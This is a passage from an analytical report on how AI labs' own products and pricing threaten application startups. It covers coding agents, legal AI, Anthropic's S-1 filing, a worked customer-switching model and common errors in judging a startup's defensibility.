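The price squeeze is strongest in the market for individual developers, where flat subscriptions include a generous allowance. Large companies mostly pay the labs by usage. Sacra reports that a self-service enterprise account at Anthropic costs $20 per seat a month, plus usage at list price. The average developer in the earlier example, who uses $230 of tokens a month, would cost the company $250. A startup that charges 10% more than list price would bill $253, only $3 more, so it can compete on the product unless the lab gives its largest customers big discounts.

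The Information reports that large companies moved "en masse" from Cursor and Copilot to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Price doesn't explain the move, because Claude Code became expensive and many companies have stayed with it anyway.

PitchBook argues that these customers will be hard to win back because Claude Code has become part of the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations, so replacing the model underneath wouldn't dislodge it. But Copilot and Cursor were already established in some of the same companies, and that didn't protect them. Many companies may also have added Claude Code without dropping what they had, which would explain how Cursor's revenue tripled during the same months. If so, that would slow Cursor's decline, but companies could add a new rival alongside Claude Code in the same way.

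Some of Anthropic's customers were already looking for cheaper options. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a startup founder who called the risk of companies moving to cheaper models "existential". In August, PYMNTS' *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that customers were replacing Anthropic's most powerful model with lower-cost ones. Microsoft, a large buyer of models, reportedly began replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money (Wheatley, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was promoting Codex to businesses, and its president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026).

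An assessor should therefore consider individual developers and large companies separately. User counts are most useful for individual developers, who can try another agent in an afternoon. For large companies, spending per account matters more, because a company can keep all its seats on one product while sending most of its work to another.

### Legal software

Legal software is a second test case, at an earlier stage. In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 free, open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. One of them reviewed contracts, sorted nondisclosure agreements and helped with compliance. Within days, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by as much as 18%, and shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell by nearly 20%. Monasterio cites a Bloomberg estimate that software, financial services and asset management companies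 together lost about $285 billion in market value.

The fall shows what investors feared, but it is weak evidence of what law firms did. A plugin of this kind consists largely of written instructions and connections to other systems, so a startup that sold little more than good instructions had reason to worry. Westlaw is different because it contains decades of edited legal material that a model doesn't have. Law firms also usually subscribe to such databases for several years at a time, so even if Thomson Reuters lost many customers, its revenue would fall slowly.

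Investors in legal AI startups were not put off for long. Harvey, which sells AI tools to large law firms, was valued at $8 billion in a funding round in December 2025 and at $11 billion in March 2026, after the plugins came out. By October, the combined valuations of legal AI companies had reached $20 billion, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026). But these valuations are forecasts, just like the share prices that fell. Renewal rates would be much better evidence, but Harvey and its rival Legora are private companies and don't publish them. The first renewals of one-year contracts signed before the plugins came out are due by January 2027.

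The labs have since moved further into the market. On September 17, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its newest model for legal work, with controls for confidential client material. OpenAI offered it directly to law firms, and to Harvey and Legora for use in their own products. The announcement included 26 plugins that let lawyers reach other companies' products from inside ChatGPT. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, notes that the announcement named only four of those companies, Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters and the document-management company iManage.

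A plugin puts Harvey in front of lawyers who already use ChatGPT, and Harvey would struggle to buy that distribution. But those lawyers may come to see ChatGPT as the product and Harvey as one of its features. Hydari and Muzaffar warned specialist companies about this danger. OpenAI would also see which plugins lawyers use most.

LawFuel concludes in its headline that the labs will "get the rent" whichever legal startup wins. Whether they do depends on how hard they are to replace. If competition between labs pushes the price of using a model down toward the cost of running it, as *Up the Stack* predicts, Harvey's model suppliers will earn a lot of revenue from Harvey but little profit. But a startup that can use only one lab's model would have to pay whatever that lab asked.

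Spellbook, which makes software for drafting and reviewing contracts, tried to punish a supplier for competing with it. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered contract review with Claude for Legal. A lab can therefore lose some revenue by entering a customer's market. But switching suppliers has limits, because OpenAI had itself entered the legal market two months earlier.

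### What Anthropic's stock-market filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated October 26, 2026, is the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public. Together with a later amendment, it contains the most detailed public figures on how much a lab depends on its customers.

Anthropic seems to have a reason to be careful with the companies that buy its models. According to Sacra's summary, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue. Sacra does not say how many of these are application companies, but losing one could cost Anthropic more than a billion dollars a year.

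Monasterio thinks that Anthropic will enter its customers' markets anyway. Anthropic had made about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and he argues that it has "no choice but to scale". Commitments that large are a good reason to expect Anthropic to look for revenue everywhere, but they are also a reason for it to keep large buyers of tokens, whose usage fills the same data centers. His argument is strongest for markets in which Anthropic sells few tokens today and could sell many more through its own product. In October, Anthropic said only that it might compete with application startups from time to time.

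The filing is less useful for judging how many customers leave. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers of a year earlier, including any that left, now spend about nine times as much as they did then. Retention can be this high even if many customers left. If 100 customers spent $10,000 each last year, and 50 of them left while the other 50 now spend $180,000 each, net revenue retention is still 900%. An investor would need to see the share of customers who left and the share of the previous year's spending that came from them.

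Customers have also committed little to Anthropic in advance. Contracts covered $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, about 11 weeks' worth at the third quarter's pace. That figure may exclude contracts that charge only for usage, so the true commitment could be somewhat larger. Growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on models that users liked less and on strong competition from OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic's customers respond quickly to model quality, and an application startup that can switch models easily is in a good position to bargain.

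Another risk is that Anthropic could use the money raised from its share sale to buy software companies, put Claude inside their products and block other models, according to *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* by the research firm Forrester. A startup could then be competing with its own supplier, which would own an incumbent and have its distribution.

### Checks on dependence

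The assessor can start with the share of the startup's price that goes to one lab in model fees. Suppose the invoice startup charges $120 a month and pays $15 in model fees at list price, or one-eighth of its price. Even if a lab could run the model for free, that saving would let it undercut the startup by only $15. The coding startup described earlier spent $230 on tokens for a product that sold for $100, so the lab's cost advantage was decisive. A startup is far more exposed to a squeeze when its price mostly covers tokens than when it mostly covers other work.

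Next, the investor should recalculate the startup's margin at list price. Many startups pay less than list through volume discounts or free credits, and the lab can withdraw both. If the invoice startup has a 40% discount, it pays $9 in model fees and its gross margin is 75%. At list price the margin is 70%, and if list prices doubled it would still be 57.5%. The investor should repeat the calculation for the 10% of customers who use the model most, because a startup that charges a flat price can lose a lot of money on them.

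A startup may spend little on a model and still find it hard to replace, so it should show that it has tested a substitute, and the investor can ask for the results. Engineers run the same few thousand difficult invoices through the current model, a model from another lab and one that the startup could download and run itself. They reset any confidence thresholds to suit the new model, and record the error rates and the hours spent adjusting the product. A startup that already sends a few percent of its live work to the substitute has stronger evidence than one that only has a plan.

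A startup should compare the time this takes with the notice period in its contract. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days. If the invoice startup's customers insist on a new three-month audit whenever the underlying model changes, 76 days isn't enough, even if the engineers finish in a week. The startup can avoid the gap by having the auditor approve the substitute in advance.

The assessor should also check whether the contract lets the lab cancel if the startup changes ownership, and whether the startup has any right to future models. If the founders hope to sell the company, the assessor should list the likely buyers and estimate which suppliers would stop selling to each of them.

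Finally, the assessor can estimate what the lab would gain by entering. If the invoice startup has 1,000 customers and pays list price, the lab earns $180,000 a year in revenue from it. A market of 10,000 customers at $120 a month is worth $14.4 million a year, which is tiny for a company with annualized revenue of $80 billion, so the lab probably won't build a dedicated invoice product. It may still ship a general agent that reads invoices well enough, as it did with contracts, so it is worth repeating the test on the startup's own cases with each major release of a general model.

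## Combining the estimates: a worked example

The tests so far produce separate figures for the price gap, the difference in error rates, the cost of switching, and the rate at which a rival finds customers. A small model can combine them to estimate how many customers the startup will lose. The startup's figures below are invented.

### The basic case

Suppose 1,000 transport companies each pay a startup $2,000 a month for software that checks their freight bills. A rival builds a similar product and charges $1,500.

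| Input | Value | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| g, the rival's monthly price advantage | $500 | Compare quotes given to real customers |
| q, the monthly value of the startup's better quality | $200 | Count the rival's extra errors on the same bills and multiply by the cost of fixing one |
| H, the months a customer considers | 12 | Ask customers how often they review suppliers |
| S, the highest switching cost | $12,000 | Run trial migrations for a sample of customers |
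| Monthly reach | 10% of customers not yet reached | Ask customers whether the rival has made them an offer |

A customer that the rival reaches moves if

(g − q) × H > its switching cost

A customer who moves to the rival gains $300 a month, or $3,600 over 12 months. Switching costs are spread evenly between zero and $12,000, so 30% of customers have a cost below $3,600 and will move when the rival reaches them.

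After 12 months, the rival has reached 72% of the startup's customers, leaving 0.9^12, or 28%, unreached. The startup loses 30% of the customers the rival has reached, which is 21.5% of all its customers, and keeps 785.

The rival's reach affects how quickly the startup loses customers, and the switching rule limits how many it can lose. After three years the rival would have reached 98% of customers, but the startup would have lost only 29%. A bigger discount would raise the limit. If the rival charged $800 instead of $1,500, every customer it reached would switch. Taboga makes the same point about AI models, that switching costs slow customers down but don't hold them when the price gap is large enough.

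### Cheaper migration

If migration tools cut S to $6,000, 60% of the customers the rival reaches will move, and the startup loses 43% of its customers in a year instead of 21.5%.

Halving the cost is plausible. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 internal code migrations over a year, in which a language model generated about three-quarters of the code changes. Developers who used the system estimated that it halved the total time, but their estimate covers only labor, which is one part of a customer's switching cost.

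Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* that their AI system proposed 2,333 migrations of internal software. At least two months later, the teams that owned the software had accepted only 729 of them. Most of the others had received no decision, because the teams still had to review, test and deploy each change. Teams accepted 34% of the changes in a campaign where the system could build and test the software before asking anyone to review it, and 10.5% in another where many faults appeared only after deployment.

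These migrations were not urgent and offered the teams little immediate benefit. A transport company that saves $300 a month has more reason to finish migrating, but it will also want to check that the new product catches the same billing errors. An assessor can estimate the cost of labor separately from the cost of checking and risk. Suppose the customer with the highest switching cost faces $8,000 for labor and $4,000 for checking and risk. Tools that remove three-quarters of the labor would cut its total from $12,000 to $6,000.

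*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will eliminate lock-in that consists only of the work of migrating. Lock-in would remain where customers can't export information the vendor holds about them, or where other parties refuse to move. For example, if hundreds of carriers submit their bills through the startup's website, a transport company that leaves has to persuade them to use another one. Agents may weaken this kind of lock-in too, by making it easy to use both systems at once.

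### A rival that arrives early

Switching costs usually grow as customers use a product, because they add rules, connect other systems and train staff. Suppose S rises by $500 for each month since the startup signed its customers. The table shows the effect of the rival's arrival date, with q still at $200 and S held constant during the rival's first year.

| Rival arrives after | S on arrival | Reached customers who move | Customers lost in the rival's first year |
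|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3,000 | 100% | 72% |
| 12 months | $6,000 | 60% | 43% |
| 18 months | $9,000 | 40% | 29% |
| 24 months | $12,000 | 30% | 21.5% |

A rival that arrives after six months takes every customer it reaches, because the $3,600 gain exceeds even the highest switching cost. Migration tools that halve S after two years do as much damage as a rival that arrives a year earlier.

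Faster copying matters mainly because it leaves the startup less time to build q and S. If q and S didn't grow, a rival that came 18 months earlier would take the same share of customers, only sooner. Kim and colleagues are similarly concerned that easy imitation may reduce the returns to sustained development.

A startup that expects a rival within months may have to rely on quality. To keep half of the customers that the rival reaches after six months, the startup's quality lead would have to be worth $375 a month instead of $200. That may be achievable if learning from usage data brings the largest improvements early. Raising S to $7,200 would also keep half of them, but S grows by $500 a month, so that would take more than 14 months.

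### Adding new customers

Suppose another 1,000 transport companies buy such software for the first time during the rival's first year, and the rival reaches 500 of them. Those 500 have no switching costs and would be $300 a month better off with the rival, so they all choose it. The other 500 choose the startup.

The startup ends the year with 785 old customers and 500 new ones, or 1,285 in total. It has grown by more than a quarter, but its share of the market has fallen from 100% to 64%. Cursor was in a similar position in early 2026, when its revenue rose quickly while its share fell.

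The startup's customer count would not fall until the rival had won more than 785 of the 1,000 newcomers, so a founder who watches only that count would notice the problem very late. The startup's share of new buyers would show the problem from the first month.

### What the model leaves out

The startup could respond by cutting its price by $100 for everyone. If it earned a margin of $1,400 a month on each customer before the cut, only 20% of the customers the rival reaches would then move, and the startup would end the year with 856 of its original customers instead of 785. It would earn about $310,000 less over that year, because most of the discount goes to customers who would have stayed anyway. But by the end of the year it would be earning about $15,000 a month more than without the cut, because the extra customers would make up for the lower price.

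The startup can also discover something else that customers want. A new feature worth $100 a month to each customer would retain as many of them as the price cut without reducing the margin. It would add about $780,000 to the startup's profit over the year, so it would be worth building if it cost less than that. The rival can copy the feature too, which would end the benefit, so the startup needs to keep making discoveries. The model treats q as fixed and can't show whether the team can do that.

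The result also depends heavily on switching costs being evenly spread. If every customer's cost were exactly $6,000, the average in the basic case, none would move for a gain of $3,600. If migration tools then halved the cost to $3,000, every customer the rival reached would move. An assessor who knows only the average can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how many customers would move, and should measure the cost for small, medium and large customers separately.

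Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to this rival. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar examined the 2025 revenue of about 200 companies built around AI. The median company kept 40% of its revenue from existing customers over a year, not counting increases in their spending. Companies whose products cost more than $250 a month kept 70%. If the freight startup lost 30% of its customers this way and the rival took 21.5% of the rest, about 550 of the original 1,000 would remain.

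The model also assumes that a customer considers the rival's offer only once, but the rival will improve its product and approach customers again. Some customers will split their work between the two products, and others may build their own. If a supplier withdraws its AI model, q could fall for every customer at once. In the startup's favor, the rival may be unable to afford its discount for long.

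### Two published procedures

Two frameworks published in 2026 cover more factors than this model but don't estimate how many customers a company will lose.

In *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, a white paper from Stanford's CodeX center, Mandal and Sinha (2026) rank five protections for companies that sell AI to a single industry. The weakest is workflows and screens designed for particular customers, which competitors can rebuild. Next come specialized tools connected to the industry's older systems, then built-in regulatory compliance, then customers' data combined with carefully selected outside data. The strongest is software that captures the judgment of expert practitioners. Mandal and Sinha think distribution, engineering and efficient operations can strengthen these protections but can't protect a company alone.

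Mandal and Sinha support the ranking with company examples, many of which rely on the companies' own figures. They don't test whether higher-ranked companies keep more customers. Harvey, an example of the second-weakest level, was valued at $11 billion. Accordance, a tax and accounting startup and an example of the second-strongest level, had raised $13 million and signed up just over 50 accounting teams. They give no example of a company at the top level. The examples don't show that the order is right, although size doesn't measure defensibility and Accordance is young.

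An assessor who follows the ranking might give too little weight to a rival's distribution. General Electric's sales and service network helped it overtake the inventor of the CT scanner. The assessor might also overrate captured judgment. Mandal and Sinha claim that each new customer widens the lead it provides, but learning curves usually flatten. The ranking is more useful as a checklist of what a rival must rebuild. It also helps in estimating S, since a customer that has built a product's compliance features into its own supervision and records must validate everything again if it switches.

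Mandl and colleagues propose a formal scoring method. They rate a company from 1 to 5 on nine measures and combine the ratings into two scores, which must also stay between 1 and 5.

- Exposure, the pressure AI puts on the business, starts with the higher of two ratings: how easily AI could replace the benefit customers pay for, and how easily a rival could rebuild the product. It rises by 1 if pressure from competitors or customers is rated at least 4. It then rises or falls by 1 if AI clearly weakens or strengthens the business model.
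- Resilience, the ability to cope with that pressure, starts with the lower of two ratings: how well protected the company's position is, and how well it adapts. It rises by 1 if technical maturity and the ability to carry out projects are both rated at least 4, and falls by 1 if the economics of its AI work are rated 2 or lower.

In an invented example from Mandl and colleagues, a company scores 5 for exposure and 4 for resilience, which puts it in a favorable category called "AI-Ready Compounder". Three assessors rated its ability to carry out projects at 3, 4 and 4, and the method uses the middle rating. If a second assessor had chosen 3, resilience would have fallen to 3 and the company would have been in "Acute Threat". Mandl and colleagues recommend marking scores close to a boundary, and an investor should look at those scores before the category name.

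Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested the method. They propose to compare independent assessors' ratings and to check early scores against companies' later prices, margins and customer access.

Taking the lower rating can hide an important improvement. If the freight startup gets a 2 for adaptation, raising its protected-position rating from 2 to 5 doesn't change its resilience score, even though that could correspond to raising S from $3,000 to $12,000, which cuts the first-year loss from 72% to 21.5%. The method also produces one result per company, but a startup may be safe from one rival and very exposed to another. An assessor can correct for this by rating the startup separately against each serious rival.

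### Common errors and the signs that expose them

The number of copies of a product does not show how many customers it has lost. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found 575 possible open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They also examined the Craft suite, 12 applications modeled on products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, which its developers built in 12 days of public work. In their own plans, the developers rated the median application 50% ready for real use. Some established products kept growing alongside their imitators. Yearly installations of the developer tool Postman through Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software, continued to rise while those of Bruno, an open-source alternative, reached 54% of Postman's.

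The sign of this error is a rising number of copies with no change in renewals or in the share of new buyers won. An assessor should still ask about sales that never happened, since these don't appear in a startup's cancellations. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents reported that their employer had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it make what it needed.

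**Trusting annualized revenue.** In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, two months after widespread reports of $68 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the higher figure included partners' gross revenue. *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reports that founders and investors question whether startups separate active business from contracts that haven't produced sales yet. Poyar also points to contracts that customers can leave after three months, which 70% to 80% of them do. The warning sign is a figure that shrinks sharply when the assessor asks for last month's net revenue from customers who used the product.

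Rising retention can be mistaken for growing loyalty. Suppose 500 of 1,000 new customers are committed and 500 are only curious. Each month 95% of the committed customers stay, but only 50% of the curious ones. Overall retention is 72.5% in the first month, 79.5% in the second and 85% in the third, although nobody has become more loyal. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, attribute much of the usual rise in a group's retention to this sorting, in which less committed customers leave first. Median revenue retention among Poyar's AI companies rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September, and he suspects that many early "tourists" had left. The sign of sorting is that new groups of customers stay no longer than earlier groups did at the same age.

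The assessor's earlier tests can expose other errors.

| Error | Sign that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Taking growth as proof that the lead is safe | The startup gains customers but wins a smaller share of new buyers each quarter |
| Treating a benchmark lead as a quality lead | Customers who try both products on their own work won't pay more for the startup's |
| Valuing data by its volume | Removing the data barely raises the error rate |
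| Mistaking contracts for loyalty | Few customers renew when they are free to leave |
| Measuring a rival's reach by the number of licenses sold | Few of its licensed users opened the feature last week |
| Assuming that a low model bill means low dependence | No substitute model passes the startup's own tests |
| Relying on an old estimate of rebuilding time | An engineer with current coding agents rebuilds the main functions in far less time |
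| Judging the startup against only one rival | The answer changes when the assessor repeats the calculation for its model supplier |
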